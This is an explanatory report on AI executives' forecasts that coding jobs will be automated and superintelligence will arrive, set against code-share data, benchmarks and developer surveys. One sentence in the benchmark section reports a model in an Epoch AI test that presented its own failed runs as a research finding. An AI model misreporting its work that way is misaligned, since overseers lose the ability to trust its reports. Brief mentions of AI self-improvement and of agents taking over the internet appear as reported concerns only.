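# Forecasts of superintelligence and of the end of software jobs, and why executives and developers disagree

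## What exactly is being forecast?

On 20 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a World Economic Forum session in Davos that AI models might be "six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. He prefaced the estimate with "I don't know", according to the Forum's transcript. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) opened with the claim that Amodei believes engineers may soon be "an extinct species", and International Business Times UK ran the story under the headline *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. Within three days, *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be* (Shontell, 2026) summarised the forecast as engineers being "six to 12 months from being obsolete".

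Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies have predicted that AI will soon do all of a software engineer's work and that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task) is at most a few years away. Many developers doubt the prediction about their jobs, and researchers are divided over superintelligence. Part of the disagreement is about what will happen, and part comes from people using the same words for different events.

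### Four claims about jobs

Commentators on software work tend to run four claims together:

- AI writes most of the code.
- AI does most of a developer's tasks.
- Companies need far fewer developers.
- The occupation disappears.

A hypothetical company has ten developers, who each spend a quarter of the week writing code and the rest working out what customers want, designing the system, reviewing changes and tracking down bugs. The company brings in coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Soon the agents write 95% of the new code, but this replaces slightly less than a quarter of the team's working hours, and the developers spend some of the time saved checking the agents' work.

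Anthropic itself looked much like this in early 2026. Mike Krieger, who heads its Labs group, said that its model Claude was writing "effectively 100%" of the code for most of its products, according to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'*. When someone on social media asked why Anthropic still needed engineers, Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent, answered that somebody has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. Anthropic was then advertising 26 software engineering jobs in infrastructure and 24 in product engineering and design. These vacancies are weak evidence of how AI affects hiring, since nobody knows how many Anthropic would have advertised without it, but they do show that a company can still be hiring engineers after AI takes over writing its code.

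Now suppose the invented company's agents improve until they do 70% of everything the team used to do, reviewing and fault-finding included. Whether the company needs fewer people then depends on how much software it wants:

developers needed = 10 × (software wanted, relative to before) × (share of the work left to people)

If the company wants the same amount of software as before, it needs 10 × 1 × 0.3 = 3 developers. If it wants twice as much, it needs six. If cheaper development leads it to want a little over three times as much, all ten keep their jobs, even though AI does most of their old tasks. The formula is crude because it treats all hours of work as interchangeable, but it shows that forecasting headcount partly means forecasting demand for software, which tests of AI models can't measure.

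If the company does cut the team to three, those three are still software developers, and a small firm that could never have paid for a team of ten may now hire one of the other seven. The occupation disappears only if the share of work left to people falls to zero, or so close to it that nobody hires a specialist for the remainder. The words "maybe all" in Amodei's sentence matter so much because the number of developers could rise or fall if AI does most of the work, but the formula gives zero if AI does all of it, however much software the world wants.

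At Davos, Amodei gave separate timelines for AI's abilities and its effect on jobs. He thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, perhaps a little longer, but that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear in one to five years. He attributed the difference to lag and the labour market's ability to adapt. He discussed headcount only at his own company, where he could foresee needing "less and not more people" at junior and then intermediate levels.

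### What coding agents can do in late 2026

The best agents can now build large pieces of software from a clear description, but they still fail at much ordinary professional work. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, wrote in November that if he can imagine a piece of software and describe it clearly, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 can build it. Agents' first attempts at his everyday coding problems had become generally right only a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer had the same model design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype that starts up on a laptop. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index,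 a test built from real freelance projects, against 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Tests based on organisations' internal work are less encouraging. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), agents attempted ten tasks in private code licensed from real businesses, and the best agent, running Fable 5.1, had a success rate of 38.8%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular work from their research organisation, Epoch AI, and the top models met 65% of the criteria that an employee would have to meet. One model set a limit so low in a pilot experiment that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none reached the employee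 standard. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning, so the results are more relevant to office work in general than to programming, and the models did better on the coding and data analysis tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real use than benchmarks imply.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

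Forecasts of more powerful AI need to be separated in the same way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done the most to define the milestones, first in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and then in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by its members Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026).

| Milestone | Meaning | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI that can take over a leading AI company's coding | The company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
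| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do all of AI research and development | A company would prefer it alone to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks; no threshold is agreed | In one strict version, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task | Its lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median professional |

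If the ten developers worked at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, the lab would have an automated coder once it would rather lose the ten than its AI agents. That test only compares two losses, so a lab can pass it and still find its engineers worth their salaries. Even if the agents do all the coding, the lab may still rely on people to choose which experiments to run and to judge what the results mean, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has that skill too, but it might be mediocre at law or medicine. An AI that also equals the top experts in those fields would count as AGI under nearly any definition based on mental work, but it could still be well short of superintelligence.

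AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors define it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, also requires working robots, and said at Davos that AGI was five to ten years away. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick used a weaker definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the definition. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any evidence about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

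Forecasters also mean different things by "superintelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but he uses the word for an AI that can fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project would call that a superhuman AI researcher and reserve "superintelligence" for a much more capable AI.

The argument about jobs is connected to the argument about superintelligence because AI that automates coding could lead to AI that automates research. At Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research are used to produce the next generation of models faster, and the process repeats. This is recursive self-improvement, and if it works, the pace at which AI takes over coding will affect how soon superintelligence arrives.

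The loop in which AI speeds up AI research may not work, or may not work quickly. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, but every experiment also needs some of the lab's limited computing time, so extra coding speed helps less and less. Further acceleration has to come from research taste, the ability to choose experiments that yield more from the same machines. Amodei named chip manufacturing and model training time as parts of the loop that AI cannot simply speed up. Hassabis added that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output can be verified, whereas a prediction in physics or chemistry may need a laboratory test. He said that coming up with the right question is harder still, and he called the full closing of the loop "an unknown". It is therefore consistent to expect automated coders soon and superintelligence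 later. It is much harder to defend expecting superintelligence soon while developers keep most of their present tasks.

### Dates, odds and medians

To be scored later, a forecast needs a date, a measure, a probability, and a clear scope, meaning whose code or jobs it covers. Amodei gave a date, since 12 months from the Davos session is 20 January 2027, but no measure, and "most" of what engineers do could refer to their hours or their tasks. "Might" fits a 20% chance as well as an 80% chance, so no outcome could refute the forecast. He had also just been talking about engineers inside Anthropic, so it is unclear whether he meant them or the whole profession. One checkable version would be a 70% chance that, in January 2027, coding agents will complete at least half of the tasks assigned to software engineers at the fifty largest American software companies, with no person editing the code.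 A single miss would still prove little, because a forecaster who gives 70% odds should be wrong three times in ten.

A milestone can be defined exactly and still be impractical to test. The AI Futures Project's strict standard for AGI rests on a hypothetical in which someone drops the AI into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Nobody will run that trial, and no lab will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an automated coder, so people may argue for months or years over whether these milestones have already been reached.

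Forecasters usually summarise their view with a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Readers can easily mistake a median for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a one-in-ten chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, even odds by mid-2032, and a one-in-ten chance that it would take until after 2085. He therefore thought full automation by mid-2027 was possible but unlikely. A journalist who quoted only one of the three dates could have made him sound like an alarmist or a sceptic.

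Medians also change, sometimes by years within months. By April 2026, Lifland had moved his earlier, to mid-2030, after agents improved faster than he and his colleagues expected. In November, after an estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, the group judged that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. From the same evidence, Mowshowitz put the chance below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His estimate may be only a few percentage points below the group's, although the group calls the outcome likely and he does not.

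### Executives and practitioners

In this report, an executive is someone who runs a company that builds or buys AI, such as a chief executive or technology chief. Bill McDermott of the software company ServiceNow, for example, told Shontell that he had vowed not to lay off employees, even as AI agents replaced some job functions. A practitioner does technical work, either as a software developer like Willison or as an engineer or researcher at an AI company. Founders with research backgrounds belong to both groups. Amodei and Hassabis both have a background in neuroscience, and at Davos Amodei said that being led by researchers was a strength of their organisations. Such founders know the technology first-hand and also have companies to finance. The chair of the Davos session noted that Anthropic was raising money around the time Amodei made his forecast.

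## What have executives predicted, and what came true?

Most of the forecasts that executives have made about AI since 2025 cannot be scored yet, because they have no date or fall due between 2027 and 2030. The few that have fallen due were late or wrong. The most quoted forecast is Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It was wrong for the software industry as a whole, though it probably came true at Anthropic about a year after the deadline.

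In the table, quotation marks enclose the speaker's own words, and the last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI will do the work of most mid-level engineers (paraphrase) | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| 10 March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | 10 June to 10 September 2025 | Wrong for the industry; about a year late at Anthropic |
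| 10 March 2025 | Amodei | In 12 months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | 10 March 2026 | Wrong for the industry; unproven at Anthropic |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields, in two to four years | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI does "maybe half the development" on one project within a year | About April 2026 | No stated measure |
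| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI has built systems "smarter than people in many ways" | None | Too vague to score |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Superintelligence is "now in sight" | None | Too vague to score |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Target: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| December 2025 | Marco Caronna, GitLab | AI will lead to larger development teams (paraphrase) | None | Open |
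| 20 January 2026 | Amodei | AI "might" do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 | Open; "all" looks very unlikely |
| 20 January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities (paraphrase) | End of the decade | Open |
| February 2026 | Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | Fears that AI will ruin software companies are overblown (paraphrase) | None | Open |
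| June 2026 | Christian Klein, SAP | "A chance" that "no one" will be developing software at SAP in three to four years | June 2029 to June 2030 | Open |
| 22 November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | "Superintelligence is arriving" | None | No date to score |
| 22 November 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Already | Wrong under the usual definition |

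Zuckerberg first forecast, on Joe Rogan's podcast, that AI would do most of the work of a whole grade of engineers. A year later, ITPro judged that this "hasn't quite materialized". He had already made a much more modest forecast by April 2025, when, according to NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he expected AI to do perhaps half the development on a single project within the next year.

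Klein, who gave his forecast to the Australian Financial Review, also told the newspaper that SAP needs "product managers who can vibe code", meaning people who get software out of an AI by describing it in ordinary language. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) reports him as adding that fewer developers need not mean fewer employees. If product managers spend their days directing coding agents, SAP could employ nobody with the title of developer and still have plenty of people making software. Anyone judging the forecast in 2030 would then have to decide whether those product managers count as developers.

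### How companies count AI-written code

Code share is the percentage of a company's new code that AI generated. Companies measure it in different ways, and the choice can matter more than the AI does. Suppose that in one week the ten developers from the earlier example merge 100 changes, which total 10,000 lines. (Merging a change means accepting it into the codebase that everyone shares.) All of the following could be true of the same week:

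| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that AI wrote entirely | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Merged lines | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines, minus 1,000 that ordinary software tools generated | 8,000 of 9,000 | 89% |
| Merged lines, plus 10,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 9,800 of them by AI | 17,800 of 20,000 | 89% |
| Changes in which AI wrote anything at all | 95 of 100 | 95% |

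A company can also count accepted suggestions. Many coding tools propose a few lines at a time, which the developer accepts by pressing a key. The tool can record those lines as AI-written as soon as they are accepted, even if the developer later rewrites half of them. Counting lines when the code is merged avoids this problem, but someone then has to work out which lines came from the AI.

AI's share of code, however it is defined, doesn't measure how much human work has disappeared. If the ten developers still write 2,000 lines by hand and their agents go from 8,000 merged lines to 38,000, AI's share rises from 80% to 95% even though the developers type as much as before. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) similarly argues that AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises the share while adding little to useful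 output. Its guess is that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive.

### The 90% forecast at Anthropic

Amodei made the forecast in an interview before an audience on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He was fairly firm that AI would write 90% of code, saying "I think we'll be there", but he said only that "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code 12 months on. He didn't specify whose code, but he was talking about programming in general, so most listeners would have taken him to mean the industry's. It is therefore charitable to judge him on Anthropic's code alone.

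Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the coding agent Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). By the autumn, after the forecast's six months had run out, a Redwood Research author estimated the share at about 50%, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% than 50% if it included every script that anyone found useful, even once, but the author doubted that people hearing the forecast had pictured throwaway scripts.

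In October 2025 Amodei nonetheless told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, as Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* (2025) reported. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly", a qualification that Mint's headline omitted. That same month NPR asked Boris Cherny for a percentage. He would say only that Claude Code wrote "most code", because Anthropic was "still working on the science" of a precise number.

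Missing the forecast isn't very damning. Redwood Research's author reads "three to six months" as implying roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, so Amodei should have expected to be wrong about one time in three. The author's own unpublished forecast would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving twice the probability to what actually happened, which here would be about 70% for a miss against Amodei's 35%. The author objected more to the inaccurate claim of success than to the forecast. I think that's right, because an ambitious forecast does little harm to a speaker's credibility if the speaker will admit when it fails.

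In early 2026, Anthropic's staff gave higher figures for AI-written code than the company later measured. Cherny said in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, and that he had submitted 49 changes in two days, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). In February, Krieger said the share was "effectively 100%" for most products. In June, Anthropic published a measured figure of just over 80% of the lines merged in May.

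A footnote in *When AI builds itself* explains most of the gap. The leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The company can't trace all of Claude's work, and ordinary software tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. Krieger was also talking only about most products, which excludes some products and any code that isn't part of one. His statement and the 80% figure could both be accurate, but Cherny's statement is hard to reconcile with that figure unless he was using the broader count.

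Most recently, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. It also said that engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the code went into use without human corrections. The figure comes from internal records, and Anthropic warns that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics. I'd still trust this figure more than a remark on stage, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus.

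Another figure in the filing shows why the missing definition matters. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). Anthropic had put the multiple at eight for the second quarter. Output may have risen more than fivefold in three months, but the second-quarter figure described code merged by the "typical" engineer, while the third-quarter figure averages code contributed by all engineers. A few engineers running many agents could raise the average far above the typical engineer's output.

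At Anthropic, the 90% forecast had not come true by its due date on the usual measure, merged code. It probably came true between May and September 2026, eight to 12 months late. On the broadest measure, which counts every script, it may have been right or nearly right in autumn 2025. The forecast of "essentially all" code was due in March 2026. The measured share two months later was just over 80%, which doesn't show that the forecast came true, but Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so he can't strictly be wrong.

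### The 90% forecast in the rest of the industry

Outside Anthropic, the forecast was far from accurate. Google is a leading AI developer and has a strong incentive to use its own tools, but AI was writing only 50% of its code in late 2025. In September, The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025) asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the article also quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI. He thought 90% was plausible for the parts of a website that users see, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

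The share of code written by AI has risen since. *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* (Thubron, 2026) collects figures from executives and companies, and *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds one for OpenAI.

| Company | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chime | 84% | Shipped code that involved AI assistance; 29% four months earlier |
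| OpenAI | About 80% | Code that its models wrote or co-wrote, April 2026 |
| Google | 75% | Code; 25% in October 2024 |
| Snap | More than 65% | New code |
| DoorDash | About two-thirds | Chief executive's estimate |
| Airbnb | 60% | Chief executive's estimate |
| Robinhood | About 50% | Chief executive's estimate |
| Fubo | About 35% | Code completed with AI |
| Compass | 30–40% | New code |
| Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories, for some projects |

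Thubron warns that these numbers aren't directly comparable, and the worked example shows how much two methods can differ. Chime counts anything that AI assisted, so its 84% may mean less AI-written code than Google's 75%. Microsoft's figure dates from spring 2025 and is probably well out of date. Still, no company in the table reaches 90% by any method. Most of these companies are technology firms that chose to publicise their numbers, and banks, hospitals and government departments probably have lower shares. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) put the range for software companies other than Anthropic at 25% to 40% early in the year, but gave no source.

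One argument that the industry has passed 90% after all is based on the number of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software is built. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025 and was recording 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making a billion commits a year and AI accounted for all the growth, AI's share would be 13 out of 14, or 93%. But commits vary enormously in size, and nobody knows how many of the new ones belong to software that anyone uses. The surge also came in 2026, too late to meet the original deadline.

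The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole in September 2025, and company figures are not good evidence that it has since come true for the software that businesses run on. AI's share of code did rise, but more slowly than forecast. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had predicted that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years. That now looks cautious, since the AI-generated share at Google went from 25% to 75% in about 18 months.

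### The forecast that falls due in January 2027

Amodei's Davos forecast has about six weeks left to come true. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. The company also said that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that human review had become a bottleneck because engineers couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it. In September its engineers were still directing and reviewing the work. AI may well be doing most of an engineer's former tasks inside Anthropic, but it is not doing all of them "end to end". Outside Anthropic, even "most" is doubtful, because the best agent completed fewer than two in five of the tasks that Specific Labs drew from private business code. I expect that in January "maybe all" will clearly have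 failed, and that people will argue about what Amodei meant by "most".

Press coverage has made that argument harder to settle. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he hedges his forecast about tasks with "I think, I don't know, we might be", but HNGN reported that he "did not frame his remarks as speculation". By 6 February, less than three weeks after he spoke, a widely shared post, which Sakshi Post's *Anthropic CEO Viral Video* (2026) reproduced, said he had predicted without qualification that the whole profession of software engineering would be "completely obsolete in 6-12 months".

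Something similar had happened in 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may be" sentence correctly but ran it beneath a photo caption saying that AI would be writing all code in a year, and the article described the prediction as one that could kill thousands of jobs. Immediately after that sentence, Amodei had said that programmers would still have to specify what the software is for, make the overall design decisions, fit the code together with other people's, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as such tasks remained. He added that AI would "eventually" take over those "little islands" too, but gave no date.

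Amodei, like journalists, has retold his forecast loosely. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of the code at "70, 80, 90%", but the forecast would have failed at the low end of that range and come true at the high end. He also suggested that people thought it had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Some may have thought so, but the better objection was that AI wasn't writing 90% of the code.

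The claim that AI would replace software engineers in six to 12 months circulated again in September 2026. It appears to have been recycled from the Davos forecast, since its wording was nearly identical to the headline of Small's article of 21 January. Anyone who took it as new would have moved the deadline from January 2027 to September 2027. A separate warning that Amodei gave that month may have added to the confusion, because it had the same time frame, but it was unrelated to engineers' jobs. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes his worry that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

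### Executives who disagree

Many executives don't expect developers to disappear. Caronna, a field technology chief at the software company GitLab, told ITPro that AI would create larger development teams. Benioff has said that AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers. At Davos, Shontell heard opinions ranging from the replacement of every job to a decade of job growth. Taso Du Val, who runs the freelance network Toptal, told her that demand was rising in many areas. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, called the worry about job losses way overblown.

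Two of the best-known sceptics were disputing claims other than the end of software jobs. Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, was rejecting the "SaaSpocalypse", the fear that customers will use AI to build their own software and stop paying for subscriptions. Software companies could survive that with far fewer developers, or fail while their former customers hire more. According to a Fortune headline from September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called other AI leaders "irresponsible" for spreading "doomsday narratives". That complaint was about frightening the public and doesn't imply a forecast of how many programmers there will be in 2030.

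The sceptics' predictions are even harder to check than the enthusiasts'. Amodei gave timeframes in months, whereas "larger teams" has no date and "not quite ready" is compatible with being ready next year. The sceptics have had no conspicuous failures partly because their predictions are less specific.

Amodei himself has made one of the clearer statements on their side. In the same conversation with Benioff in October 2025, he said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" and might need more, because each can do more with AI's help. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. That fits his statement, although the count includes everyone from researchers to salespeople, and few companies have revenue growing as fast as Anthropic's. At Davos in January 2026, he foresaw needing fewer junior and intermediate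 people. The two statements are compatible if the first describes AI that does 90% of the coding and the second describes AI that does nearly everything, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of his view.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

Amodei's predicted dates for more powerful AI have been fairly steady. In early 2025 he said that a model with the abilities of a Nobel laureate across many fields would exist by 2026 or 2027. That March he said it was two to four years away, with 70% to 80% confidence. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away but might be considerably further off. The early end of his range has stayed near 2027 as that year has approached, which is to his credit, because AI forecasters have often kept their predictions the same number of years away.

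His description of what is coming has been less consistent. In March 2025 he described models "as intelligent as" Nobel Prize winners, which is roughly AGI. In the 2026 essay he imagines 50 million minds "much more capable than" any Nobel Prize winner, which is closer to superintelligence. If a model in 2027 matches top scientists without surpassing them, only the 2025 description will have come true.

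Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is reasonable for a forecast about the end of the decade but much too large for one about the next three to six months, and the 90% forecast missed by about that much. By September 2026 he thought progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to improve itself.

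Hassabis has changed his forecast less. At Davos he repeated his estimate from a year earlier, a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought one or two ingredients might still be missing. His forecast is one of the more specific in the table because it includes a probability and a date.

Altman and Zuckerberg mostly made claims that are hard to prove wrong. Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*, reports that Zuckerberg based his claim on "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems improving themselves. Altman's statement that OpenAI had built systems smarter than people "in many ways" sets a low bar, since calculators and search engines already outperform people in some ways. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more useful because it has a date, but it may not be a forecast,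 since companies can set targets they expect to miss.

In November 2026 two executives made claims about AI's present abilities. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that coding was "nearly solved" and that the gaps still keeping AI from greatly surpassing people in every field were "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He was responding to an announcement from the week before, Common Dreams reported. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, by working with Claude. On the same day as Wang's statement, Musk went further and declared that superintelligence was already here, as Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence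 has arrived'* (2026) reported.

Musk is wrong under the usual definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually every cognitive task. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but in the same month none of the six models that Epoch AI tested met its employee standard. Those models may have lacked know-how rather than intelligence, as Wang could argue, but know-how is part of doing a cognitive task well, and he gave no date by which AI would have it.

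## What do developers and lab staff expect?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, far more developers expected to keep their careers than to lose them, though many thought there would be fewer software jobs overall. Staff at the frontier labs who have spoken publicly are mostly worried about losing control of AI rather than about jobs, and some expect AI to surpass people at almost everything soon. Several lab leaders have said much the same.

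### How developers use AI and how far they trust it

The largest of these surveys comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), it collected them between June and August. The survey has 103 questions, and fewer than half of the respondents answered the ones about attitudes to AI.

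TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reported that about two-thirds of developers use coding assistants or agents and 17.2% use no AI tools. Of those with an assistant or agent, 73% use it daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Developers mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to help deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Of the 14,428 people who gave an opinion of AI tools, 62% were favourable and 21.5% unfavourable.

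Stack Overflow also asked how much people trust AI's output in their work, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
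| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows to conclude that 87% of developers have some trust in AI, and compares this with 31% in 2025. Much of the jump probably comes from how Stack Overflow counts trust, since the 87% includes developers who would use AI only for low-risk work. The 6.6% is more relevant to Amodei's Davos forecast, because doing an engineer's job from start to finish includes making important decisions. But it measures trust in the summer of 2026, and developers could be slow to trust a tool that already deserves it.

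Experienced developers rate AI's solutions less highly than newer developers do. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers between May and July 2026. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% said AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more, according to ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026).

None of these surveys is a random sample of the profession. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Stack Overflow reports that 64% of people now visit less for simple questions, and developers who have stopped visiting altogether may never see the invitation, so the survey may miss some of AI's heaviest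 users. The State of Web Dev AI survey, with 7,258 respondents in 2026, probably over-represents AI users. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes the organiser's warning that a survey about AI is likely to attract developers who already use and care about it.

### What developers expect for their own jobs

Surveys about job worries give very different figures, mainly because they measure different things. One of the smallest surveys is the most useful here because it covers replacement directly. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) asked 204 people in software work from 38 countries to rate their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. They recruited respondents through their own contacts, LinkedIn and referrals.

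The State of Devs survey ran from 5 July to 5 September 2026 and drew 5,463 developers, according to the French article *C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs* (2026). ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* describes a survey of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, which the software services company Adaptavist published in November 2026. The table gives the answers most relevant to jobs, with the questions paraphrased.

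| Survey | Fieldwork | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giray and colleagues | May–November 2025 | AI will replace my current role within five years | 21% agree, 62% disagree |
| Giray and colleagues | May–November 2025 | AI will reduce the number of software jobs within five years | 54% agree |
| State of Devs | July–September 2026 | Will you have to change career within five years, for reasons beyond your control? | 26% likely, 50% unlikely, 24% neutral |
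| Stack Overflow | June–August 2026 | Concerned that AI may replace them | 17% |
| Adaptavist | Published November 2026 | Anxious about long-term career prospects | 54% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | The local job market is good | 18% agree |

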